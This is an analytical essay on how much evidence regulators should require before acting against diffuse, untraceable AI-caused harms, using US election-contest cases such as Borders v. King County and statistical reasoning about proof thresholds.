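# What Burden of Proof Should Trigger Intervention Against Diffuse AI-Caused Harms

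## Harm that is real but cannot be traced to a cause

Diffuse harm is spread over many people and shows up in totals, but nobody can trace it to a cause in any one case. Air pollution, for example, raises the number of deaths in a city, but a doctor can seldom say which patients would have lived in cleaner air. Several of the harms that people blame on artificial intelligence (AI) are similar, so authorities have to decide how much evidence they need before they act and who should have to supply it.

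Campaigns that use AI-written messages and faked voices or faces may change some votes, but the secret ballot hides which ones. Long use of chatbots may make some people ill, but their cases are hard to tell apart from those of the many users who would have fallen ill anyway. A tool that screens job applications or uploaded videos may reject one group more often, although no single rejection shows the bias. Fraudsters who use AI to write and voice their approaches can increase a country's losses, but hardly any victim could show that the fraud would have failed without AI. Attackers who use AI increase the number of computer break-ins, and an investigator can often say how a break-in happened but not whether it would have happened without AI.

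The legal scholar Kolt (2024) calls such effects "diffuse societal harms" and points out that the organisations building AI systems do not bear them and so have little incentive to pay for safeguards. Wilf-Townsend (2026) draws a more exact distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, a study of class actions. In a "probabilistic wrong", statistics show that some members of a group suffered harm, but nobody can determine which members. In an "aggregate wrong", the conduct wrongs nobody in particular and is a wrong only when taken as a whole. Wilf-Townsend imagines a company that trains a language model on the books of many obscure authors without permission. Removing any one author's book would not make the model worse, but removing all of them would leave the company with nothing to sell.

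*Diffuse harm* here mainly means probabilistic harm, whose victims nobody can name. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a narrower "systemic" category, limited to harms that exist only in aggregate. That category would exclude an illness that strikes individual chatbot users, because the harm first arises where a person uses the system.

### An invented example and four questions

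Suppose ten million people use a chatbot for a year. A certain illness strikes 100 people per million in the general population, so one would expect 1,000 cases among the users without the chatbot. Doctors count 1,100. About 100 of these patients would have stayed well without the chatbot, but nobody can tell which ones.

Discussions of harm that cannot be traced to a cause tend to conflate four questions: whether a breach occurred, whether it caused harm overall, how much harm it caused, and which individual cases of harm it caused.

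A breach concerns what the company did. If it skipped a safety test that the law required, for example, an inspector can establish that from documents without counting patients. But knowing whether a company broke a rule doesn't establish whether it caused harm, since a breach may hurt nobody and a company that kept every rule may still have caused the 100 extra cases.

Whether the chatbot caused harm overall depends on how the number of cases compares with the number expected without it, and chance is the easier rival explanation to assess. When 1,000 cases are expected, the count typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) through chance alone, so an excess of 100 is hard to attribute to chance. If the chatbot had only had one million users, doctors would have counted about 110 cases where they expected 100. Chance alone typically moves that count by 10, so nobody would have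 noticed the excess.

A rival explanation that is harder to rule out is that chatbot users may differ from other people to begin with. If troubled people take to chatbots more readily, users will fall ill more often even if the chatbot does nothing to them. Much of the real evidence on mental health cannot rule this out. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 young Americans in which 34% had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and links that use to more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But people with symptoms have the most reason to look for support. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about loneliness. When a user grows more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to the assistant because of it, or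 both, and only repeated observations with suitable comparisons could separate these. Public discussion often treats such a link as a cause. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, covered a paper arguing that extensive use "can be linked to" psychological harm and suicide, under a headline in which the chatbots "appear to be causing" the harm.

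The amount of harm is also uncertain. In the invented example, the best estimate is 100 extra cases, but with counts of that size chance alone leaves a range from roughly 35 to 165. The 100 is also a net figure. If the chatbot made 300 people ill and kept 200 others well, doctors would still count 1,100 cases. For real chatbots, the size of the effect is mostly unknown. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog essay, describes a review in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* that narrowed 3,137 candidate papers to 119 and catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots. The reviewers acknowledged that it remains unclear how often faults such as invented facts, bias and flattery occur and how they affect users.

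Better records would sometimes show which individual cases an AI system harmed, but sometimes there may be nothing to find. Wilf-Townsend shows this with a scenario drawn from a real lawsuit against Google, in which a video platform's moderation tool rejects Black creators' videos about 20% more often than similar videos by others. One could test whether bias caused a particular rejection by running the video through a fair tool. But several fair tools that are equally accurate overall will give different results for that video, so the test has no single baseline. A chatbot that varies its replies at random adds a further difficulty, because the same customer in the same circumstances may get different advice on each attempt.

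### Who must prove what, and how well

The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing. It usually falls on whoever brings the claim. When harm is diffuse, this rule decides much of the outcome before any evidence is heard. If each patient in the invented example has to show that the chatbot caused her own illness, all 1,100 lose, including the roughly 100 whose illness it did cause. If the company instead has to show for each patient that it did not cause the illness, it loses all 1,100 cases, about 1,000 of them wrongly. Both results are far from the truth, and the losing side could not change them by being more diligent.

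The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. American law has three main standards, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Addington v. Texas* (Burger, 1979). In an ordinary dispute about money, the claimant needs a preponderance of the evidence, or proof that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, when more than money is at stake, for example in some fraud cases and in deportation. Courts rarely put numbers on these standards, but some theorists translate them into probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives typical figures: above 0.5 for preponderance, about 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and above 0.95 for the criminal standard.

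In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger described a standard of proof as a way to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard, because a man who stands to lose his liberty should not have to share the risk of a mistake equally with the state. But it also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Psychiatric diagnosis seldom yields certainty, Burger reasoned, so under that standard a state might fail to commit many patients who badly needed care. This reasoning matters for diffuse harm because a standard that the available kind of evidence can never meet amounts to a decision not to act. Among standards that the evidence could meet, the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

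Courts dealing with toxic substances also distinguish general from specific causation, terms that Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain for American judges in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*. General causation means that an agent can cause a disease, and specific causation means that it caused the disease in a particular person. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, which helped to establish general causation. In the invented example, the users' rate is only 1.1 times the general rate, a ratio that epidemiologists call the relative risk, and the inference from the group to any one patient is far weaker. Green and colleagues state that group studies cannot settle an individual's case, and that the many judges who have used them for that purpose went beyond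 what epidemiology can show.

General causation also differs from total harm, because a substance may be able to cause a disease without having caused any cases at the doses people received.

The best way to establish general causation is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people by lot to be exposed or not. Exposing people to a suspected poison would be unethical, so most epidemiology is observational. A trial of chatbots is easier to justify because people use them for their benefits, and researchers could, for example, pay volunteers to stop for some months. But detecting a small rise in a rare harm takes a very large trial. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise from 100 to 110 cases per million, researchers would need more than 16 million people in each group, which only a company with a very large user base could manage. For a common outcome such as low mood,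 a far smaller trial would be enough.

Even if a court accepts that an AI system caused an injury, someone must still link the injury to a particular party's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information on their risk management, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* treats such difficulties as reasons to regulate risks in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. *Beyond the individual* (2021) likewise proposes mandatory impact assessments, public monitoring, and rights to information and access to justice that would not depend on showing individual harm.

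### What counts as intervention

Intervention means any official step against a harm. The mildest steps include requiring a company to report incidents or hand over data. More severe ones include ordering a warning or a design change, fining the company, and taking the product off the market. Annulling an election is the most severe, since it sets aside the choices of everyone who voted lawfully. It would be odd to require the same proof for all of these, and much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from people having different steps in mind.

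Even the lightest intervention can miss diffuse harm if its rules consider one event at a time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds this gap in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. European rules, by contrast, require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. The paper tests the gap on two cases. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, and each image alone might not rate as severe. The paper also estimates that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Only the ChatGPT case is diffuse in the strict sense, because each Grok image has an identifiable victim and a known source. In the Grok case, the rules miss the scale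 of the harm. The ChatGPT figure includes people who would have shown these risk factors anyway, so it doesn't estimate how many people the product harmed.

### Why elections are the best model, and where they stop being one

Election courts have dealt with untraceable harm for a century, and they have had to be explicit about it partly because ballots are secret. Once an ineligible person's vote is in the box, nobody can identify it, so a court may know that 500 people voted unlawfully without knowing whom they voted for.

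Elections also have a margin, so the parties can work out exactly what a challenger would have to show. Suppose a candidate won by 400 votes. If 300 ballots were unlawful, they cannot have decided the outcome, even if she received all of them. If 500 were unlawful, they could have decided it only if more than 450 were for her.

Someone has to take office, and courts often have to rule on a disputed election within days or weeks, too soon for better studies. A court that does nothing in effect confirms the declared winner. Judges therefore had to decide which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

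Unlike a disputed election, most AI harms have no margin that decides the outcome and no deadline for a ruling. Each extra patient harmed by a chatbot matters as much as the one before, with no threshold at which the effect becomes decisive. Without a deadline, a regulator can order more data, act provisionally and revise its decision. It can also reduce the harm by degrees, with a warning or a limit on session length, whereas a court must usually let an election result stand or set it aside. Because people use the product every day, a regulator can have its design changed and watch whether the rate of illness falls, which is impossible with a past election. However, cases continue to accumulate while the regulator waits.

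AI influence on voters falls between the two. Like a dispute over unlawful ballots, it involves a margin of victory and a deadline, but nobody can count swayed voters the way officials can often count unlawful ballots.

### Five views on the threshold

The threshold is the level of evidence at which an authority may or must intervene. The outcome test requires proof that an irregularity changed the result. The doubt test requires only that the irregularity leave reasonable uncertainty about what the result would have been without it. The breach test requires only that someone broke a serious rule, whatever the effect on the result. A precautionary threshold lets an authority act on a plausible, scientifically grounded risk before anyone has proved harm. An error-cost threshold sets the required probability of harm by comparing how bad a false alarm would be with how bad a missed harm would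 be.

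## Requiring proof that the result changed

The strongest argument for the outcome test comes from *Borders v. King County*, a lawsuit over Washington State's November 2004 election for governor. The first count put the Republican, Dino Rossi, 261 votes ahead of the Democrat, Christine Gregoire. A machine recount cut his lead to 42, and a hand recount put Gregoire ahead by 129 votes out of 2.8 million. In January 2005, Rossi's campaign and seven voters contested the result in court. They alleged no fraud by any official. They argued that nobody could tell which candidate had received more lawful votes, and asked for a new election.

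Judge John Bridges ruled in June, after a nine-day trial. Bridges (2005), in *Court's Oral Decision*, counted 1,678 illegal votes, thirteen times the margin. Felons who had no right to vote cast 1,401 of them. Another 252 were provisional ballots that officials should have held back until they had checked the voters' registration. Nineteen were cast in the names of dead people, and six people had voted twice. Only five of these voters, all felons, told the court whom they had chosen. Four had voted for Rossi and one for the Libertarian candidate, Ruth Bennett. There was no evidence of the choice made in the other 1,673 votes, and Bridges upheld Gregoire's election.

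### What the law required

*Procedural Fairness in Election Contests* (Douglas, 2013) explains that the right to contest an American election exists only by statute, so Bridges had to apply the threshold that the legislature had written. The rule dates from 1865 and still stands in the Revised Code of Washington's *Illegal votes* (2023). A court may set aside an election for illegal votes only if subtracting the illegal votes shown to have gone to each candidate would leave the winner with fewer votes than a rival. A separate provision requires challengers who allege mistakes or misconduct by election officials to show that the misconduct procured the winner's election, so the challengers had to prove causation on either ground.

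Bridges followed a 1912 Washington decision, *Hill v. Howell*, which treats an illegal vote as lawful if nobody knows who received it and both candidates are innocent of wrongdoing. In practice, the challenger must find the illegal voters and prove how they voted, usually through their own testimony. The Election Law Program's *Election Law Manual* (2022) calls this the direct-evidence approach and reports that most American jurisdictions require such evidence.

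Bridges also held the challengers to the clear-and-convincing standard, but this did not decide the case, because he found that they had failed to prove causation even by a preponderance of the evidence. They had no evidence that Gregoire had received a single illegal vote.

The challengers' simplest argument was that illegal votes outnumbered the margin. Bridges replied that this would not be enough even if there were 2,820 illegal votes, as they claimed in closing. The statute requires proof that illegal votes changed the result, and an excess over the margin shows only that they could have. Seven months later, four state representatives proposed the Washington State Legislature's *Providing for a special election if an election is declared void* (2006), which would have required courts to annul any election in which illegal votes exceeded the winner's margin. If the rerun could not take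 place before the term began, the two leading candidates would have drawn lots to hold the office in the meantime. The legislature did not adopt the change.

### How lopsided the illegal votes had to be

The missing evidence would have had to show that about 54% of the unattributed illegal votes went to Gregoire. Subtracting the four proven votes for Rossi raises her lead from 129 to 133, which the office of Secretary of State Sam Reed later gave as the final margin. If the remaining 1,673 illegal votes all went to the two main candidates and Gregoire received *g* of them, removing them takes *g* votes from her and 1,673 − *g* from Rossi, so her lead falls by 2*g* − 1,673. The lead disappears when *g* is 903, so if she received 904 or more, Rossi had really won. Some illegal voters will have chosen a minor candidate or skipped the race, but allowing for them at the statewide rate of about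 4% barely changes the percentage.

The two candidates had split the overall vote almost evenly. If the illegal voters had been a random draw from the electorate, Gregoire would have received about 837 of the 1,673 votes, give or take 20, and the chance of her reaching 904 would have been roughly 1 in 2,000. The serious worry was therefore that these voters, mostly felons, had favoured Gregoire at a rate four percentage points higher than everyone else. Groups of voters often differ by far more than that, in either direction, so this calculation does not show how likely it was that the wrong candidate had taken office.

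### Proportionate deduction

Rossi's side tried to show with statistics how the illegal voters had voted. Two professors, Anthony Gill and Jonathan Katz, used a method called proportionate deduction, which assumes that illegal voters in a precinct voted as the precinct did. Suppose 500 people vote in a precinct, 300 for Gregoire and 200 for Rossi, and ten of those votes are illegal. The method subtracts six votes from Gregoire and four from Rossi, so her lead falls by two. The analyst repeats this in every precinct with illegal votes and adds up the reductions. If the total is larger than the statewide lead, the result changes. Applied to the challengers' list of illegal votes, the method turned Gregoire's win into a loss by about 133 votes.

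The challengers' list of illegal ballots was easier to attack. Christopher Adolph, a political scientist who testified for the Democrats, broke it down by precinct in *Report on the 2004 Washington Gubernatorial Election* (2005). Each side had searched where finding illegal votes would help its case. Of the 1,183 ballots on the challengers' list, 541 came from precincts that Gregoire had won by at least 23 points, and only 83 from those that Rossi had won by 18 points or more. The Democrats' lawyers had then searched too and found 743 more felons who had voted, 498 of them in Rossi's strongest precincts.

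The result depended on which list was used. Using the Democrats' list alone, Adolph found that proportionate deduction increased Gregoire's lead to about 325 votes. With the two lists combined, she led by about 67, and the probability that removing the illegal votes would change the winner was about 5%. Bridges concluded that the challengers' data were neither a full count nor a random sample, and that Gregoire would have won on this kind of evidence if it were admissible.

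Even with a complete list, the assumption would have been open to attack. Inferring how individuals behave from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. In Adolph's example, poorer states tended to vote for George W. Bush in the 2004 presidential election, but within each state richer people were more likely to vote for him. Guessing how individuals voted from the state averages would have got the relationship backwards.

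Adolph also tested the assumption against the sex of the felons who had voted. If felons resembled their precincts, 46.9% would have been men, but 75.3% were. Katz's way of calculating the margin of error gave a range of 43.8% to 50.1%, far below the true figure, because it took the assumption for granted and measured only chance variation around it. Bridges had an example from his own courtroom. The four felons who had voted for Rossi lived in precincts that Gregoire won, so the method would have subtracted most of their votes from her total.

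Newer methods of inferring individual votes from totals can work when a group makes up a large part of some precincts. If nine in ten residents of a precinct belong to one ethnic group, the precinct's total is good evidence of how that group voted. But illegal voters never made up more than about 4% of a precinct, and in each of the 1,344 precincts that had any, the official totals were compatible with all of them voting for Gregoire and with none of them doing so. Adolph called the attempt to estimate their choices "hopeless".

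Adolph was working for one side, but anyone with the data could repeat the test on sex. It shows that the assumption can fail badly on a trait where felons plainly differ from their neighbours, though not that it was wrong about votes. Bridges also relaxed his own rule at one point. He reasoned that the illegal voters, being mostly men, were less likely to have voted for a woman. That is also an inference from a group to its members, and he had no evidence about these particular men beyond the five who testified. His ruling did not depend on this reasoning, because the burden of proof lay on the challengers.

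### Why courts keep the test strict

Bridges reasoned that the state constitution gives the choice of a governor to the voters, so a court should leave the result alone unless the election is clearly invalid. He added that overturning this one because "one judge picks a number" would be an act of "judicial egotism". An annulment would also have thrown out 2.8 million lawful votes to remedy 1,678 illegal ones.

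A second election would not necessarily give a truer answer either. Judge Noel Fidel, writing for the Arizona Supreme Court in *Huggins v. Superior Court* (1990), pointed out that some lawful voters will have died or moved before a rerun, and others will not care enough to vote twice. Candidates with money and a standing organisation can mobilise again faster than their opponents, and the rerun may also include illegal votes.

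Finality matters more the longer a dispute lasts. By the time Bridges ruled, Gregoire had been governing for five months. In Election Law @ Moritz's *Refusing to Unseat a Governor Despite a Flawed Election* (2005), the election-law scholar Edward Foley wrote that few people by then wanted to remove her, though he thought the public might well have preferred a quick rerun if officials had declined to certify a winner in December. He concluded that states should settle such disputes before inauguration day. In an earlier comment, Election Law @ Moritz's *When to Redo an Election* (2005), he argued that illegal votes above the margin need not mean a rerun if parties had a fair chance to challenge names on the voter list before polling day. That argument is weaker for Washington, where officials in 2004 had no statewide database for looking up felons.

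A looser test would also give losers a reason to contest every close race. The 1,678 illegal votes made up about 0.06% of the total, and a diligent search would probably find a similar share in many large elections. Under the 2006 bill, a candidate who lost by a margin that small could have had the result annulled by finding enough illegal votes, and the two party lists in *Borders* show how the search would go. A candidate who expected to lose narrowly might even arrange some illegal votes to have grounds for a challenge. The drafters seem to have foreseen this, because the bill barred any candidate who had procured illegal votes from the rerun. New York's highest court gave a similar reason for enforcing election law strictly, warning that a loose reading risked "inviting mischief" by candidates and their supporters. This prediction about behaviour could be tested in Massachusetts and South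 Carolina, where courts already order new elections when illegal votes exceed the margin.

*Lake v. Hobbs* is a good example of the weak statistics that courts worry about. Kari Lake lost the 2022 race for governor of Arizona by 17,117 votes and blamed faulty ballot printers in Maricopa County. Her expert testified that the faults had kept people from voting, and he put their number at about 16% of the county's election-day turnout. He inferred this because about 50 fewer people than expected had completed his exit poll, and he chose 16% because it was the share needed to change the outcome. On appeal, Chief Judge Cattani (2023) rejected the claim and required "a competent mathematical basis" for concluding that the result would plausibly have been different. The state's supreme court later vacated part of the opinion on other grounds, as the Arizona Court of Appeals (2024) noted in another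 case.

### Wrongs that nobody can attribute

The main objection to the outcome test is that it lets illegal votes stand whenever nobody can trace them, which is nearly always the case under a secret ballot. In *Huggins*, Bret Huggins lost a 1988 primary for county attorney to Dale Patton by eight votes, and sixteen votes were illegal. Fifteen came from independents whom officials had wrongly allowed to vote in the Democratic primary, and one came from a felon. Assuming each of the sixteen voted for one of the two men, the wrong man won if at least thirteen voted for Patton. Huggins could not prove how any of them had voted, so the trial court ruled against him.

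Fidel thought the burden of direct evidence "virtually impossible" to meet, and unfair even where a challenger could find the voters. Illegal voters may refuse to testify, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. Those who support the winner have a reason to refuse, because the illegal vote then stays in the count. Those who do testify may lie, since by then everyone knows how many votes would change the result. The same doubt applies to the five felons in *Borders*. Bridges found them credible, but a felon who wanted Gregoire to stay in office could have helped her by claiming to have voted for Rossi. Forcing people to reveal votes they cast in good faith would also violate the ballot secrecy that Arizona's constitution guarantees.

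Fidel was also persuaded by Huggins's complaint that a remedy becomes harder to get as illegal voting grows. The figures in *Borders* support this. Foley asked what would have happened if there had been 16,780 illegal votes instead of 1,678. Gregoire led by 129, so the result would have been wrong if just 50.4% of the illegal votes had gone to her. The true winner would have been almost as uncertain as a coin toss, yet the votes that nobody could attribute would still have counted as lawful.

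Arizona dealt with this by using proportionate deduction as a screen. In *Huggins*, the court deducted six votes from Patton and nine from Huggins, which increased Patton's lead from eight to eleven, and confirmed his victory without making anyone testify. Fidel admitted that the method is partly arbitrary, because the illegal votes might all have been for one candidate, but defended it as neutral between the candidates and no further from the truth than the alternatives. The court did not decide what should happen if the deduction produced a different winner, so the method could be used to uphold a result but had not yet been used to overturn one.

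Hickey (2008) argues in *Accuracy Counts* that courts should go further and adopt "complete proportionate deduction" as the remedy. Certifying the declared winner may deny the office to the candidate who really won, and a new election lets a different electorate choose. He thinks statistics best reconcile accuracy with finality and public faith in the process. He is right that upholding the result is also a guess. A court that leaves 1,673 unattributed votes in the count names the same winner as if they had split evenly, and it has no more evidence for an even split than Gill and Katz had for the split they assumed.

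But an estimate improves on the default only if it is better than a guess, and in Washington nobody could show that it was. Which candidate the estimate favoured depended on the list of votes used, and its assumption that felons vote like their neighbours failed the one test that could be checked. In the Center for Statistics and the Social Sciences' *Statistical Issues in the 2004 Washington Gubernatorial Election Contest*, expert witnesses from the trial proposed that statisticians prescribe methods for future close elections. Applying a method that everyone had accepted before the vote to a neutral official's list would remove the suspicion that a party had chosen whatever favoured it, but it would still not show whether felons vote like their neighbours.

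Washington's courts have been less strict when the direction of the harm was clear. In a 1974 county race, Kenny Foulkes led by 37 votes until a recount put Gordon Hays ahead by 71. A document examiner testified that on 46 ballots someone other than the voter had marked the vote for Hays. Nobody could establish how many ballots had changed between the counts, and the ones experts had identified fell short of Hays's margin. The state supreme court nevertheless upheld an order for a new election. Utter (1975), in *Foulkes v. Hays*, reasoned that demanding a "smoking gun" would leave a clearly valid claim without a remedy. The statute on illegal votes did not apply, because it concerns people who vote unlawfully, not ballots that someone alters afterwards. The evidence also differed from that in *Borders*, where the court knew the number of illegal votes but not who had gained from them.

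### The same rule for a regulator of AI

A regulator that copied the outcome test would act against an AI system only after proving that the system had changed a result, which it could almost never do. Suppose an AI-written campaign reaches 200,000 voters, and its favoured candidate wins by 2,000 votes. Each person who switches candidates moves the margin by two, so the campaign decided the race if it switched just over 1,000 people, or 0.5% of its audience. The regulator would have to prove an effect of at least that size, by clear and convincing evidence, without knowing who the 1,000 were, whereas Bridges had a list of voters. An expert could point to experiments in which similar messages changed the minds of more than 0.5% of participants, but would be assuming that these voters resembled the participants, much as Gill and Katz assumed that felons resembled their neighbours.

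Illness among chatbot users has no margin, so the nearest equivalent is to apply the rule from *Hill v. Howell* and count a case as unrelated to the chatbot unless someone proves otherwise. In the invented example, the official number of harmed users would be zero even if the excess were ten times as large.

The reasoning in *Borders* does not commit a regulator to that. Bridges rejected one statistical method because it rested on a skewed sample and an untested assumption, and a regulator can often avoid both faults. Unlike votes, chatbot use is not protected by a secret ballot that hides who used a chatbot or for how long. Relying on a finding that counties with more chatbot use have more illness would risk the ecological fallacy, because the people who fell ill might not be the users. Comparing users with non-users directly would avoid that, although the regulator would still have to ask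 whether the two groups already differed.

The reasons for strictness also apply more to some interventions than to others. Banning a chatbot, like annulling an election, would override the choices of millions of people, but a duty to report incidents would not. The argument about incentives can even support a looser standard, because if only traceable harm counts, a company gains by keeping poor records, much as the winner in Arizona gained when an illegal voter refused to testify.

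Before giving his findings, Bridges told the court that Washington's voters could demand immediate reform of the election system from their legislature and executive, and that reform would take more than new buildings and extra staff. The challengers had not proved enough to unseat a governor, but Bridges thought they had exposed enough to justify changing how counties ran elections, and that reform did not require proof of how any felon had voted.

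## Accepting reasonable doubt about the result

Under the doubt test, a court orders a new election when nobody can say with reasonable certainty who won. The challenger still has to prove that something went wrong, but not that she would otherwise have won. States phrase the test differently. *State and Federal Election Contests* (2024), a guide to the law in closely fought states, quotes a Florida court that looks for "reasonable doubt" that the certified result expressed the voters' will, and a Georgia statute on irregularities "sufficient to change or place in doubt the result".

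Officials sometimes know how many votes an irregularity affected but not which candidate it helped, and sometimes they know neither. Courts have found cases much harder to deal with when the number of votes is unknown than when only the candidate who benefited is unknown.

### Voters whose ballots left out the race

In March 2020 Steven Denny challenged Justice Lawrence Doss in a Texas Republican primary for a seat on an appeals court that covers 46 counties. Someone in the Secretary of State's office left the race off the lists sent to two of the counties, so 1,214 people cast ballots that omitted it. In the other 44 counties Denny won by 297 votes out of 91,649. The trial judge ordered a new election, and Kerr (2020), in *Steven Denny v. The Honorable Lawrence M. 'Larry' Doss*, upheld the order on appeal.

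Texas requires clear and convincing evidence in such cases, but here the evidence only had to show how many voters the mistake had shut out, and both sides agreed on that number. Under Texas precedent, an irregularity "materially affects" an election if it changed the result or made the true will of the majority impossible to determine. Denny cited a Houston court that had required the loser to prove she would have won. Kerr had to follow a different precedent, which rejected that requirement because voters would have to testify about how they had meant to vote, which Texas does not allow.

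To win, Doss would have needed 756 of the 1,214 missing votes, or 62%, after receiving just under 50% everywhere else. That would have been practically impossible if voters in the two counties had resembled the rest. They may have differed, since small counties often vote heavily for a local candidate, but Kerr did not need to consider how likely a 62% share was, because it was enough that the excluded voters outnumbered the margin.

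The trial judge thought the simple solution was to let only those two counties vote again, but both sides agreed that the law did not provide for it. All 46 counties had to vote again, and the judge urged the legislature to give courts more remedies.

### Fraud that nobody can count

George Pabey lost the 2003 Democratic primary for mayor of East Chicago, Indiana, to the incumbent, Robert Pastrick, by 278 votes. Pabey led by 199 among in-person voters, but Pastrick led by 477 among the 1,950 absentee voters. A special judge, Steven King, heard 165 witnesses and found that Pastrick's supporters had paid people to vote absentee, "assisted" them in completing their ballots at home and used vacant lots as voters' addresses. Some had also tried to keep witnesses from testifying. King called the fraud pervasive, but he could identify only 155 invalid votes, so he reluctantly let the result stand.

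Dickson (2004), writing for a 3–2 majority of the state supreme court in *Pabey v. Pastrick*, reversed that decision. Indiana law allows a new election when a deliberate act makes it "impossible to determine" who received the most votes. Dickson kept the arithmetical test for printing errors and machine faults, whose effects can usually be counted. People who commit fraud try to hide it, and participants have reasons to stay silent, so the ballots a challenger can prove invalid will be few compared with the fraud's real effect. Dickson therefore held that it was enough to show that a deliberate scheme had profoundly undermined the integrity of the election and the trustworthiness of its outcome.

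Justice Boehm, dissenting, accepted that the fraud had happened but thought the court should ask whether it had caused the result. He would have let Pabey use statistics, rather than 278 individually proven votes, to show that the true result was, more likely than not, impossible to know, but Pabey had offered no such evidence. Boehm also thought the majority's standard was too subjective for a state where many trial judges win their seats in partisan elections. He pointed out that prosecutors could punish the culprits without penalising everyone who had voted.

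The disagreement depends on how many improper votes went undiscovered. If all the improper votes were for Pastrick, he really lost if there were more than 278 of them. The investigators found 155, so the result was wrong if they missed more than about 44%. King described them as amateurs with a herculean task and too little time, so it is easy to believe they missed nearly half. Boehm, however, thought 55 of the 155 votes were valid, because those voters had merely said they would be away on election day and then were not. On his count, the investigators would have had to miss nearly two thirds for the result to be wrong.

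A North Carolina statute lets the State Board of Elections order a new election when irregularities taint the whole result and cast doubt on its fairness. *State and Federal Election Contests* quotes a 2019 order on a judicial race, in which the board explained that it can rely on this ground when evidence confirms the irregularities but nobody can determine how many votes were affected.

The board applied the statute to the Ninth Congressional District the same year. In November 2018, Republican Mark Harris finished 905 votes ahead of Democrat Dan McCready. Investigators then found that a political operative, Leslie McCrae Dowless, had paid people to collect absentee ballots, which state law forbids, and one of his workers admitted filling in votes on some of them. During the hearing Harris himself called for a new election, and the board unanimously ordered one without establishing how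 many votes the operation had changed. According to *Election Redos*, a paper on when states may rerun elections, this is the only federal election since 2000 whose result was set aside in favour of a new vote.

Kentucky's version sounds similar but is much harder to satisfy. A court there sets aside an election if it cannot determine with reasonable certainty who received a majority of the legal votes. *Electoral Corruption* (Mattingly, 2016) summarises *Hardin v. Montgomery*, in which Charles Hardin had kept his post as head of Magoffin County by 28 votes. The trial judge thought that no single irregularity justified overturning the election but that together they did. The state supreme court disagreed and applied what it called an "extraordinarily high standard".

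The supreme court found proof of only one bought vote, for $25. Hardin's opponent, John Montgomery, had received about 54% of the election-day vote but only 31% of the absentee vote, and absentee voting in the county had been unusually high. The court agreed that this was suspicious, but held that a statistical anomaly alone cannot overturn an election. Another 354 absentee ballots, more than twelve times the margin, lacked a legally required statement about where the voter would be on election day, but the court did not consider that breach serious enough to void them. In Kentucky, then, a challenger must first prove that votes were illegal before getting the benefit of the doubt about who received them.

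### Putting a number on the doubt

New York's courts have tried to decide how much doubt about an election result justifies a new election when the number of suspect votes is known. In *Ippolito v. Power* (Breitel, 1968), the winner of a party primary in Queens led by 17 votes, 1,422 to 1,405, and 101 votes were suspect, though there was no evidence of fraud. Breitel upheld an order for a new election, reasoning that a court should order one when there are enough irregularities to establish "the probability that the result would be changed"; a bare possibility is too little. In the earlier case of *Badillo v. Santangelo*, the result would have changed only if 83 of 90 invalid votes had gone to the winner, and the court let it stand.

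Two years later, the New York Court of Appeals ruled on another primary in *Matter of De Martini v. Power* (1970). The winner led by 62 votes out of 5,250, and 136 votes were irregular. Discounting those votes would have erased her lead only if she had received at least 99 of them. The judges thought that such a lopsided split "taxes credulity" in a close contest, and refused a new election.

These judges were estimating a probability by eye. In 1973 the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician Herbert Robbins published a formula for it. *Contested election*, a university statistics exercise, explains the formula using an urn of balls. Suppose two candidates received *s* votes between them, the winner led by *d*, and *k* of the votes were illegal. Each vote is a ball, with a different colour for each candidate. Nobody knows which candidate received the illegal votes, so the exercise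 treats removing them as drawing *k* balls at random.

If *X* of the *k* balls drawn belong to the winner, she loses *X* votes and her rival loses *k* − *X*. Her lead shrinks by 2*X* − *k*, and it disappears when that number reaches *d*. On average, a random draw has the same proportions as the whole urn, so her lead shrinks by an average of *kd*/*s*, to *d*(*s* − *k*)/*s*.

The actual draw will differ from this average. Each ball changes the lead by one vote in either direction, much like a coin toss, and the total of *k* coin tosses typically varies by √*k*. Nobody can draw the same ball twice, which reduces the variation by a factor of √((*s* − *k*)/*s*). The typical variation, or standard deviation, is therefore √(*k*(*s* − *k*)/*s*). Dividing the average remaining lead by this gives

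*z* = *d* × √((*s* − *k*)/(*s* × *k*))

The number *z* measures how unusual a draw would have to be to erase the lead. Under the normal distribution, or bell curve, a *z* of 1.64 corresponds to a 5% chance of reversal, and a larger *z* to a smaller chance.

For *Ippolito*, *s* is 2,827, *k* is 101 and *d* is 17, so *z* is 1.66 and the chance of reversal is just under 5%. For *De Martini*, *s* is 5,250, *k* is 136 and *d* is 62, so *z* is 5.25 and the chance is negligible. The table includes two more New York cases. Breitel called *Nodar v. Power* almost identical to *Ippolito*, and *Santucci v. Power* is one of the examples in the statistics exercise.

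| Case | Votes cast | Margin | Suspect votes | Share of suspect votes at which the winner's lead disappears | Chance of reversal under random removal | New election? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ippolito* | 2,827 | 17 | 101 | 58% | 1 in 20 | Yes |
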